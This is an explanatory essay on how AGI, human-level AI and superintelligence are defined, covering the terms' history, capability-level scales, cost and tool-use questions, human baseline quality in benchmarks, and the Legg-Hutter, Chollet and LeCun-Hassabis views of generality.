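# Human-level general AI: how to define it, and whether it comes before superintelligence

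## The terms and the question

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine that can do about the same range of mental work as a person, at least as well. "Human-level AI" means much the same thing, and "superintelligence" means a machine far beyond people at nearly everything. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words quoted in the headline of Fried (2026), *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed within days. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, disagreed. *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (Information Age, 2026) reports that he was sure people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

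The two sides were arguing without a common definition of AGI. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes Brockman himself calling it a "gray, fuzzy thing". The term has been vague since its beginnings.

### Where "AGI" came from

Two groups arrived at the phrase separately. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a conference paper about arms races. His main worry was molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines copy themselves and could produce weapons faster than a rival could respond. He saw advanced AI as a second route to the same danger. Gubrud thought people had limited the pace of weapons development during the Cold War, because they get tired, make mistakes and go home at night. A machine that could replace them would remove that limit.

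Gubrud defined AGI by its ability to replace human minds at work. The systems he described would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and be usable in almost any phase of "industrial or military operations" that otherwise needs a human mind, such as running a mine, flying an airplane or planning a battle. They would not have to work like a brain, be conscious, or have any skill the job didn't require.

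*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), by a Google DeepMind team, quotes Gubrud's definition without the words "industrial or military". METR, an organization that tests AI systems, keeps them in its overview *AGI*. Without them, the definition seems to cover anything a human mind is useful for, but Gubrud was writing about the work that factories and armies need.

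The AI researcher Ben Goertzel popularized the phrase. Around 2001 or 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad abilities, at the human level and beyond. The subject was unfashionable. In the 1990s, anyone who talked about building real thinking machines risked being taken for "a nutcase", Goertzel told Musser (2026) in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. The book's working title was "Real AI", which he knew would annoy people because programs built for one task are real AI too, he said in MIRI's interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). He emailed friends for something better, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel, who like Legg didn't know of Gubrud's paper, thought the name lacked "pizazz" but used it anyway.

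The futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using a rival name, "strong AI". In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel gives two reasons for not using it. Its natural opposite is "weak AI", which is a poor description of Deep Blue, IBM's very strong chess computer. The philosopher John Searle had also already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one. Goertzel admits that "AGI" has weaknesses too, since no real system will ever be totally general and nobody has a clear idea of what intelligence is. Legg and a colleague once collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence.

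The definition in Goertzel and Pennachin's book, which Burnell and colleagues reproduce, differs from Gubrud's. It says an AGI has "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems that it knew nothing about when it was built. This definition doesn't compare the machine with people, so a machine could meet it while doing worse than an ordinary adult at most things, as long as it could work on many kinds of problems and learn to solve new ones. The same machine would fail Gubrud's definition because it couldn't replace a person in a job. So from the start, "AGI" could mean either a replacement for human workers or a flexible learner with no particular level of ability.

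### "Human-level", and the machines beyond it

Other writers in the 1990s compared machines with people more directly. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction author, wrote in *Technological Singularity* (1993) of "human-equivalent (or greater) intelligence". The philosopher Nick Bostrom used "human-level artificial intelligence" in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) for the stage just before superintelligence. He estimated the computing power a human-level machine would need, but did not list the tasks it would have to do. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 5,000 connections. Each connection carries about 100 signals a second, and each signal holds perhaps 5 bits. Multiplying these figures gives over 10¹⁷ operations a second. A second estimate, which the roboticist Hans Moravec had scaled up from the workings of the retina, was 10¹⁴.

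These figures turned out to be a poor guide to when a machine would match a person. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer had passed Moravec's estimate, but that general AI seemed to have had no dramatic breakthrough in recent years. By that estimate, a computer had the raw power of a brain, yet it could do almost nothing that a brain does. Any useful test of "human-level" would therefore have to measure performance, which requires tasks and people to compare with.

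The two terms gradually came to mean the same thing. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, wrote of "human-level artificial general intelligence". Adding "human-level" is useful only if an AGI could also exist at some other level, which fits the definition in Goertzel's book, where there is no comparison with people. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on routes from one to the other, includes that comparison in the term itself by treating "AGI" as shorthand for human-level AGI.

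In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that would "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man", even the cleverest. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he expected such a machine to design better ones, setting off an "intelligence explosion". Good was partly answering B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because it was easier to make human brains the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a bad investment, but he thought it fairly probable that whoever could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the price. If he was right, there would be little reason to stop at the human level.

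"Superintelligence" is now the more common word. Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect that far exceeds even the smartest people "in practically every field", and he counted social skills, wisdom and scientific creativity among those fields. It could run on one computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. The definition excludes companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects. They can do things that no individual can, but they are worse than a single person at many others, such as holding a real-time conversation.

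Bostrom also mentioned "weak superintelligence", meaning a mind that has about the abilities of a human brain but runs much faster. It would be no better than a person at any problem if both had unlimited time, but with a deadline it would beat everyone. Whether to call it human-level or something more depends on whether speed is part of ability. The definitions of AGI above do not settle that, though Gubrud mentioned speed.

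Good and Bostrom both made clear that the machine has to beat the best people. "Human-level" has no such fixed standard. It might refer to a typical adult, a trained professional or the best person in each field, and their abilities differ greatly. The distance between human-level AI and superintelligence depends on which of these is meant.

In ordinary use, people often don't distinguish AGI from superintelligence. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from Marine Corps University, uses "superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence" as a single term for an intellect that greatly exceeds people in every relevant domain. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, or are asking whether the machine is conscious or has a soul.

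### How good, and at how many things

Much of the confusion comes from treating a system's level and its range as one measurement. Level is how well it does a task, and range is how many different tasks it can do. Musser gives two examples. A pocket calculator has a superhuman level at arithmetic but a tiny range, because it can do nothing else. The first large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word) had a wide range but a low level. Users could ask them for almost anything, but the models could barely put together a coherent passage.

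People who judge AGI mostly by its range can reasonably hold that it arrived some time ago. Agüera y Arcas says, "We got AGI when we started to have language." In a 2023 essay, he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig declared that AGI had arrived, on the ground that language models could do things outside their direct training. Those models were well below professionals at most kinds of work, so they would not have met Gubrud's definition. Burnell and colleagues think AGI should be both highly capable and highly general.

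AGI and superintelligence can also be placed on a single scale. *From AGI to ASI* does this with a score that Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. The score is roughly an agent's average success across every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. AGI and superintelligence are regions on this scale with no exact border between them, and a theoretical agent with the highest possible score is at the far end. This scale is useful for discussing progress in general, but an agent can raise its score either by getting better at what it already does or by coping with something new, and the total does not show which happened.

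Level and range are not quite independent either, because counting the tasks a system "can do" requires deciding how well it has to do them. Suppose that 100 tasks stand for everything people do with their minds, and that a system gives a usable answer on 90 of them, does at least as well as a typical adult on 60, and far exceeds the best person alive on 8. Its range is 90, 60 or 8, depending on the pass mark. Two people may therefore agree about all its results while one calls it general and the other calls it nowhere near human-level.

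### What has to be settled

The dispute depends partly on what counts as human-level and what counts as general. When Information Age asked Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, about OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans," she replied, "Which humans? Smarter at what?" She also wanted to know under what conditions, and with what tools and memory. Older definitions of "general" already differ, with some based on doing many tasks and others on being able to learn new ones.

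The remaining question is whether a system that is both human-level and general would come before superintelligence, arrive together with it, or not be a separate stage at all. Bostrom (1998) expected human-level AI first and superintelligence soon after. Gubrud, in the paper that introduced the term AGI, thought AI would likely develop through "varied and unexpected forms, bypassing human equivalence". Almost three decades later, Goertzel told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point".

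Human-level AI arrives when AI reaches the typical adult's mark on nearly all of the 100 tasks, and superintelligence arrives when it reaches the far-beyond-anyone mark on nearly all of them. AI that passes the higher mark on a task also passes the lower one, so it might seem that human-level AI must come first, or at the same moment, and that only the length of the gap is open to debate.

That holds only if both definitions allow the same exceptions, and often they don't. Bostrom's superintelligence has to excel in "practically every" field. Walsh was asking whether Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities, including those of an eight-year-old. A machine far better than the best person at 97 of the tasks but worse than a child at the other three could pass Bostrom's test and would fail Walsh's. By those standards, superintelligence would come first, and human-level AI later or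 not at all.

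## Human-level: which people, at what cost and with what tools

Suppose a system correctly answers 70 of 100 questions on a test about reading contracts. The typical adult gets 45, the typical practicing lawyer gets 70 and the best lawyer in the world gets 96. The system is far above the typical adult, level with the typical lawyer and far below the best one, so whether it is human-level depends on which people it is compared with. It also depends on what counts as matching them, what they cost and what help they get.

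Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that "human-level" can't define AGI because it has no fixed reference point. He would instead tie every claim of AGI to a stated set of tasks, how often each one comes up, a scoring rule and a resource budget. Similar details would make claims of "human-level" performance more useful too. For example, other people can check whether a system is "as good as the median practicing lawyer on this test, without a search engine."

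### Which people

The lowest standard in common use is the typical adult. *From AGI to ASI* puts AGI at roughly the level of the median person. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school, the equivalent of an American high-school diploma. They want to capture the full range of human ability but also to predict how systems will do in real situations, which often call for knowledge people get from schooling. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at the "versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", which sounds higher, although "well-educated" could mean several things.

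Other definitions use experts as the standard. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* reserves "full" AGI for systems that match or beat top experts at essentially all mental work, which no individual can do. It calls weaker systems "human-competitive", but describes their level as that of a typical professional in one place and an average human in another. On the contract test, a typical professional scores 70 and an average human scores 45.

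The most demanding comparison is with a large organization. *From AGI to ASI* requires a superintelligence to outperform big, well-coordinated groups of experts, while *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) requires it only to outperform every individual. A system that was better than any single person at nearly everything, but worse than a good company or research institute, would meet only the second definition of superintelligence.

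Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, offer the best-known scale. Level 0 is software without AI, such as a calculator, and there are five levels above it. Most of the five use percentiles. Someone at the 90th percentile does at least as well as 90% of the group. The last column applies the levels to the contract test, using invented scores.

| Level | Minimum performance | Score needed on the contract test |
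|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | 45 |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | 70 |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | 84 |
| 4. Exceptional ("Virtuoso" in the original version) | 99th percentile of skilled adults | 93 |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | 97 |

Above Level 1, the percentiles cover only "skilled" adults, meaning those who have the skill in question, so a system's English writing is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This hardly changes the standard for a skill that almost everyone has, but it makes the standard much higher for law or surgery. *From AGI to ASI* treats its median person as equivalent to Level 2, but Level 2 in surgery means matching the median surgeon, and the median person can't do surgery at all.

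Morris and colleagues don't always follow their own definition. They rate DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw, but the definition requires comparing it with people who can draw.

The same levels apply to narrow and general systems. A narrow system needs to reach the standard only on its own task, so AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is at Level 5. A general system has to reach it on "most" cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues expect this share to be very high but probably below 100%, and they decline to give a number. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which grades definitions of AGI on how well they could settle a dispute, marks their definition down partly because the link between percentiles and levels needs more detail.

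Even so, the scale helps sort out what people mean by "AGI". Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed in 2023 that language models were already AGI, and Morris and colleagues put that claim at Level 1. Legg's idea of a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do fits Level 2. The standard in OpenAI's charter, outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, is closer to Level 4.

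Safety researchers often also need to compare a system with the people who build or operate it, because they have to notice when it does something wrong. One scale for this purpose rates systems in a single field at a time. In chess, programs were "strictly infrahuman" in 1966, when they could do nothing that a master couldn't do. By 1986 they were "infrahuman", still weaker than masters but able to make some surprising moves. In 1991, a home computer was "par-human" against a strong amateur, winning some games and losing others. Just before 1996, computers were "high-human", playing like exceptionally strong humans, and by 2006 they were "superhuman", meaning that they always won. Around 2016 they became "efficient", meaning that advice from a human partner no longer improved their play.

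The scale has two more grades. A "strongly superhuman" system is so far ahead that even experts are shocked by how it wins, or it works in a field such as arithmetic, where a machine can be billions of times faster than a person. An "optimal" system can't be beaten, which has been true of computer checkers since 2007. The grades don't always come in this order. People can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so an optimal program isn't superhuman at that game. A program can also be strongly superhuman without being efficient, if it is far stronger than any master overall but occasionally makes a mistake that a master would spot.

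Applied this way, "human-level" describes performance in one field, which is a good reason not to use it to mean "general". The phrase also suggests that a machine has the same balance of abilities as a person, as if one that could converse as well as a person would also be about as good at arithmetic.

### What counts as a match, and at what price

AI Impacts (2014), a project that studies the future of AI, describes human-level AI as AI that can do approximately everything a human can do. It notes that this definition leaves several questions open, including which human characteristics matter. People usually don't care whether the machine looks human. They tend to mean the skills that someone would pay for, or sometimes a smaller set, such as the skills needed for AI research.

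It is harder to say what counts as reproducing a skill. Suppose machines replace every hairdresser, and their haircuts are very cheap but slightly worse in some ways. If slightly worse work doesn't count, machines could take over all human work without ever reaching human level. If it does count, the definition must limit how much worse the work can be. Customers' choices don't set that limit, since people already prefer machines to human workers for many purposes, and nobody calls those machines human-level.

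A definition should also specify how much of human behavior the AI has to cover. Some diners, for example, may always want a human waiter. AI Impacts thinks this would make little difference, so a definition that requires AI to replace people in every useful job sets the standard too high. The large surveys of AI researchers avoid the problem by leaving out aspects of tasks where being human is itself an advantage. A definition should also make clear whether the AI has to exist and be for sale, or only be possible.

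The most important distinction is about cost. Imagine a machine that can do everything a person can, for $10 billion a year. It is human-level "at any cost" but not "at human cost", because no employer would choose it over a person. AI Impacts argues that the right definition depends on the forecast. "At any cost" is enough for forecasting how the public will react to human-level AI, or whether such an AI might acquire resources illegally and cause destruction. "At human cost" is needed for forecasting job losses, very fast economic growth, or an intelligence explosion that comes from ordinary, legal AI development.

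The gap between the two depends on how fast prices fall. To compete with someone who costs $100,000 a year, the $10 billion machine would have to become 100,000 times cheaper. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, the gap would last a little over eight years. One estimate cited in the paper finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen faster since 2023, by an average factor of 13 a year, which would shorten the gap to about four and a half years. Both figures assume that the trend continues, and AI Impacts was reluctant to predict the gap at all. It noted that few existing applications cost more than ten times as much as a human, but the first human-level system might be one of the exceptions.

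The same model can also be cheap for some tasks and expensive for others. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord used METR's data to calculate what models cost for each hour a person would need. A software engineer cost $120 an hour at best. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 on two-hour tasks. An older OpenAI model, o3, cost $350 an hour on the longest tasks it could complete half the time.

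These figures may be too high. Ord warns that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates. The chart he used shows spending limits, and a model that succeeds at a two-hour task may have spent much less than the limit. Even so, a claim that AI works "at human cost" should specify the length and difficulty of the work.

### With what tools, and in which year

Suppose the lawyers in the example get a better search tool, and their typical score rises from 70 to 80. The system still scores 70, so it is now below human level even though it hasn't changed. If the lawyers may use the system itself, they could copy its answers, so it could hardly ever beat them.

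*From AGI to ASI* calls human performance a "moving target" because better technology and education keep making people more capable. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task.

The paper addresses this by specifying which tools the human experts can use and how long they have. It defines a superintelligence as an AI that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using only the technology and accumulated culture of 2010. Such a group is about the size of a whole research field or a large corporation. The paper assumes that the group could not build a superintelligence first and let it do the work. The AI would also have to finish sooner, perhaps ten times as fast.

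Fixing a date makes the definition clear, but nobody can run the test, which would mean gathering tens of thousands of experts for a decade and taking away everything invented since 2010. Any verdict would rest on a guess about how well they would have done. The date also applies only to superintelligence. The paper compares AGI with "today's humans", many of whom have an AI assistant.

The paper considers another definition that needs no date. An AI would be a superintelligence if it did just as well alone as with a large group of people helping it. This is the "efficient" grade from the chess example, applied to everything at once. The paper rejects this definition because it may be much too demanding and could give the false impression that people would have no role left. Someone would still have to use the AI to produce things that people find worthwhile.

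For ordinary tests, Morris and colleagues think the tools allowed should depend on what the test is for. They would judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with a person driving a car with modern safety aids, since that is what it would replace. Burnell and colleagues would give people the same tools as the AI. They admit that this can spoil a test. For example, questions about historical events no longer test memory if both sides can search the internet. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, object to the usual focus on how well AI performs by itself. If most people will use AI as a helper, the score of a person and an AI together may be more useful than either score alone.

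### How good the human scores are

Once researchers have settled on the group and the tools, they still have to find real people and test them, and they often do this badly. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten language-understanding tasks. The best systems beat the human score on six of them, but on almost all the tasks, the people and the systems hadn't taken the same test. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, systems answered the whole test, while people answered 100 questions, about 3% of it. The people scored 89%, and the best of the leading systems scored 92.4%. With so few questions, chance alone could move the human score by about six points in either direction, so it may account for the system's 3.4-point lead.

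Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one task to $23.75 on others, and poorly paid people may not try very hard. Some of the official answers were also wrong. One passage explains that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but when the question asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, the official answer is yes. A careful reader would be marked wrong, while a system may be marked right because it picked up accidental patterns in the training data.

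Other practices probably made the human scores too high. For six of the tasks, SuperGLUE's creators admitted only workers who had scored at or above the median in a practice round, then used the majority answer of five of them. Declerck and colleagues conclude that the evidence didn't show whether the systems or people were better. They recommend training people properly, paying them more and publishing each person's answers, so that others can calculate the best and worst scores as well as the average.

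More recent tests have fixed some of these problems, but their samples are still small. *RAIL* (2026), a test of how well models understand sound, scores people and models on the same 640 questions. Its 24 human participants answered 100 questions each, which gives about four answers per question. *AwarenessBench* (2026) tested 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 engineers. Separate groups are helpful, but in a group of 12, the 90th percentile depends on the best one or two people. *CaTS-Bench* (2025), which tests whether models can describe data that changes over time, relied on unpaid university students recruited through academic networks. Researchers would need at least a few hundred skilled people for each task to locate the 99th percentile, which Morris and colleagues use for Level 4.

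Small samples mislead less when readers know about them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, calls on developers to state how many people took part, how they were recruited, what qualifications and resources they had, and how their test differed from the AI's.

Researchers now also have to check that the people are doing the work themselves. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 participants and found that the share of responses written with AI help varied by recruitment platform, from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Measures such as asking people not to use AI or disabling copy and paste reduced this share but didn't necessarily improve the data. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers online reported seeing some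 that came from AI. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) suggests the problem may be smaller than the worst of these figures imply, but also finds that researchers routinely approve the AI-assisted submissions they receive.

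## General: many tasks, or the ability to learn new ones

Suppose 100 tasks represent everything people do with their minds. One system can do 90 of them but can't learn the other ten. Another can do only 20 but can learn any of the rest in an afternoon, so it could do all 100 within a few months. The first system is more general if generality means the range of tasks a system can already do, but the second is more general if it means the ability to learn new ones.

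People are more like the system that learns. Nobody is born able to read contracts or fly an airplane, and nobody masters all 100 tasks, but most people can learn many of them. Large language models are harder to classify. They can do a huge number of tasks when they are released, but researchers disagree about how well they can learn tasks their training didn't cover.

Each idea has a mathematical definition, and the two definitions can give the same machine very different scores.

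### Range: one score over every environment

The best-known measure of range comes from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), and *From AGI to ASI* uses it as its scale. Legg and Hutter condensed the many informal definitions of intelligence they had collected into one: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then expressed each part of that definition mathematically.

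An agent is anything that acts, such as a program, an animal or a person pressing buttons. An environment is whatever the agent deals with. After each action, the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well things are going. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins each round and the agent guesses how many heads will come up. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one, but if they are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess. The same terms can describe chess, an exam or a day's work.

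The agent's score is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), added up over every environment μ

- π (pi) is the agent, and Υ (upsilon) is its score.
- μ (mu) is one environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate, as long as its total reward is never more than 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros is long but simple, because a short program can print it. A trillion random coin flips almost certainly have no short program.
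- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million.

The weights are there partly because nobody can take a plain average over infinitely many environments. They also give higher scores to agents that prefer simple explanations. For example, almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but intelligence tests count 10 as correct, and Legg and Hutter think that is reasonable.

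Deep Blue, the chess computer, would get a very low score. It does extremely well in one fairly complex environment, which has a tiny weight, and fails in nearly all the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would score higher, because it could learn simple patterns in almost any environment.

No one can calculate the score exactly. To find K, you would have to run all the shorter programs and see whether any of them gives the same description. Some of those programs never stop, and no general method can identify all of them (the halting problem). Legg and Hutter knew this and said they were offering a definition, not a test. They suggested that a practical test could use a large random sample of environments and a measure of complexity that also counts how long a program takes to run. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) and *An Approximation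 of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) both address how to make the definition usable.

The measure also gives no extra weight to human tasks. An environment's weight depends only on the length of the program that describes it, so a simple game that nobody has played can count for far more than practicing law. Legg and Hutter wanted this because they thought ordinary intelligence tests depend too much on what people happen to value. But it also means that nobody knows how well people would score, so the measure isn't much help in deciding when a machine has reached human level. Legg and Hutter suspected that people might not score much higher than some learning programs, since much of the brain is specialized for processing input from the senses.

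*From AGI to ASI* proposes avoiding this by counting only tasks of "current and future human interest," but someone would then have to decide which tasks those are. Even the original measure isn't completely neutral, because the length of a program depends on the language it's written in. Changing the language can change which of two agents scores higher, although Legg and Hutter expected this to matter little for very capable machines.

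Legg and Hutter's measure does reward learning. An agent has to find out which environment it is in, and one that finds out sooner collects more reward. But the score depends only on the reward, however the agent gets it, so a gigantic table of answers prepared in advance would count as highly intelligent if it worked in enough environments.

### Learning: skill compared with what went into it

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, thinks a table of answers shows no intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that people misjudge machines because they are used to judging each other. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, so their skill is a sign that they can learn other things too. Deep Blue's skill was not, because its engineers had done the learning, and the program they built was useless for anything except similar board games.

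Engineers can give a program skill without giving it any ability to learn. They can build in the knowledge, as they did with Deep Blue, or supply more training data. For example, a program could store a table of millions of situations from a video game, with a good move for each. In a new situation, it would look up the most similar one and make the move listed for it. With enough stored situations, it could beat any human player. More data would make it better at that game but no better at learning, and if someone changed the rules, it would need a new table.

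Chollet therefore defines intelligence as "the rate at which a learner turns its experience and priors into new skills." Priors are whatever the system knows at the start. Roughly speaking, each task contributes this much to the score:

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Generalization difficulty runs from 0 to 1. It is 0 if the simplest method that worked during practice also works in the test, and higher if the test requires a different one. Priors are the part of the solution the system already had. Experience is the relevant new information it gained while practicing. The full formula also weights each task by its value and averages over a chosen set of tasks.

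Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 0.8 on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.5. Both start with priors of 0.1, but one needs 0.1 of experience and the other needs 0.7. The quick learner scores 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.1) = 2, four times the slow learner's 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.7) = 0.5. A system that already has the solution scores almost zero, because it has nothing left to work out.

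Nobody can calculate this score exactly either, since it also depends on finding the shortest possible programs. The two definitions differ most over a system that has the answers built in, which Legg and Hutter give full credit and Chollet gives almost none.

They also disagree about human tasks. Chollet thinks a measure of intelligence has to start from a particular set of tasks, and that for now the only sensible choice is the set that matters to people. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim, climb and play basketball, a surprising range for a body that evolved on the African savanna, but could not survive on Venus. The mind has similar limits. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points on a map, but they are worse at finding the longest route than one of the simplest computer methods.

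Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only valid one. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, one speaker accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people mean by the word. That seems right, because an experienced surgeon who has become slow to learn new things is still a very good surgeon, and a patient would care more about the skill than about how the surgeon got it.

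### The argument that people are not general

Chollet still calls human intelligence general, in a limited sense. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on AI, won't go even that far. In December 2025, as he was leaving Meta, he said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence," according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He and three colleagues then made the case at length. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue as follows:

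1. People who call human intelligence general mean either that an ordinary educated adult can do a wide range of things, or that people can learn to specialize in anything.
2. An ordinary adult can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. The range of human abilities seems wide only because people measure it with things that people can do.
3. People can't specialize in anything they like, either. Magnus Carlsen may be the best chess player ever, so he shows about how far human learning can go in chess. Yet it isn't particularly hard to write a program that beats him. Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards.
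4. Evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, such as moving around and understanding what they see. They feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.
5. Nothing else could be truly general. According to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, no single method is best for every problem. A system with limited energy that tried to learn infinitely many tasks would also have almost no energy for each.
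6. "AGI" is therefore a bad goal. If it means the human range, it isn't general, and if it means everything, it is impossible.

The chess example is weaker than it looks because it confuses how well people can do a task with how many tasks they can learn. Carlsen's losses to computers show that the best human level at chess is low compared with what is possible, but people still learn chess quite well, even though nothing in their evolution prepared them for it. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that learning something badly shouldn't count, but then their argument depends on the standard they choose, which is the level of the best machines.

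The theorem doesn't prove as much as they need either. It applies when every possible problem counts equally, in which case all methods, including random guessing, do equally well on average. But most of those problems have no pattern to learn. Legg and Hutter had already answered this objection in 2007 by pointing out that their measure doesn't count all environments equally. Chollet similarly points out that the laws of physics make some problems far more relevant than others. The theorem shows that a learner has to assume something about the world, but it doesn't rule out a learner with good assumptions mastering a very wide range of real tasks.

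The point about energy is better, because every real system has limits, but it assumes that tasks compete for the same resources. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have something in common and can hurt when they conflict. How general a system can be therefore depends on how much different tasks have in common, which researchers have to find out by building and testing systems.

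### Their replacement for AGI

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by whether the system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything people can do, or anything important that people can do. That makes eight possible definitions. On this reading, Legg and Hutter's definition is about doing anything at all, though it also rewards learning. OpenAI's charter is about doing important things that people can do, since it refers to economically valuable work.

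Some researchers reject the existing definitions of human-level general AI for one of three reasons. Some definitions are impossible to meet, some call a limited set of tasks "general," and some provide no clear way to measure progress. Progress is hard to measure under a definition based on doing tasks because someone would have to test every task, and the list keeps growing. Under a definition based on learning, researchers can measure how fast a system learns something new.

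Their replacement is "superhuman adaptable intelligence," which must be "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and able to learn useful tasks that people can't do. They measure it by how quickly it learns. They don't expect one system to do everything equally well, and think, for example, that different AIs should fold proteins and laundry.

This definition doesn't specify what makes a task useful or whether "speed" is measured in hours, examples or attempts. A machine could learn in far fewer hours than a person while needing far more examples. The definition doesn't use the word "general," but a system that can learn to beat people at anything people do would have the full range of human abilities. That is a higher standard than most definitions of AGI set. The definition also has no human-level stage, because matching people is never the goal.

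### Hassabis and Musk's reply

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, responded to LeCun's podcast remarks within days, writing that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some extent. In his view, a system is general if in theory it is "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)," and he thinks brains and today's large AI models both come close to this. He called such systems approximate Turing machines, after the mathematical model of a computer that can run any program. He also used the chess example to support his own view. The Decoder quotes him saying it is amazing that people could invent chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Elon Musk posted that Hassabis was right.

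Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people are neither universal nor general. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they don't think is obvious, people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Neither side's standard is very useful for comparing real systems. Hassabis's is too easy to meet, because unlimited time and memory make up for almost any weakness. A cheap laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, and even blind trial and error would eventually solve many problems if it never had to stop. Goldfeder and colleagues' standard is too hard to meet, because every finite system can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. By that standard, a person is no more general than a chess program. Most people want to know how many of the tasks they care about a system can learn, and how quickly.

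Much of the dispute between LeCun and Hassabis is about whether to call human intelligence "general." They agree that people can learn a remarkable range of things but have limits, and that a machine could match them. LeCun told an audience at Columbia University that he hated the term "artificial general intelligence," but Columbia Engineering reports that he also thinks machines can reach human-level intelligence. Fortune (2026) reports that at Davos in January, both men said in separate remarks that large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence.

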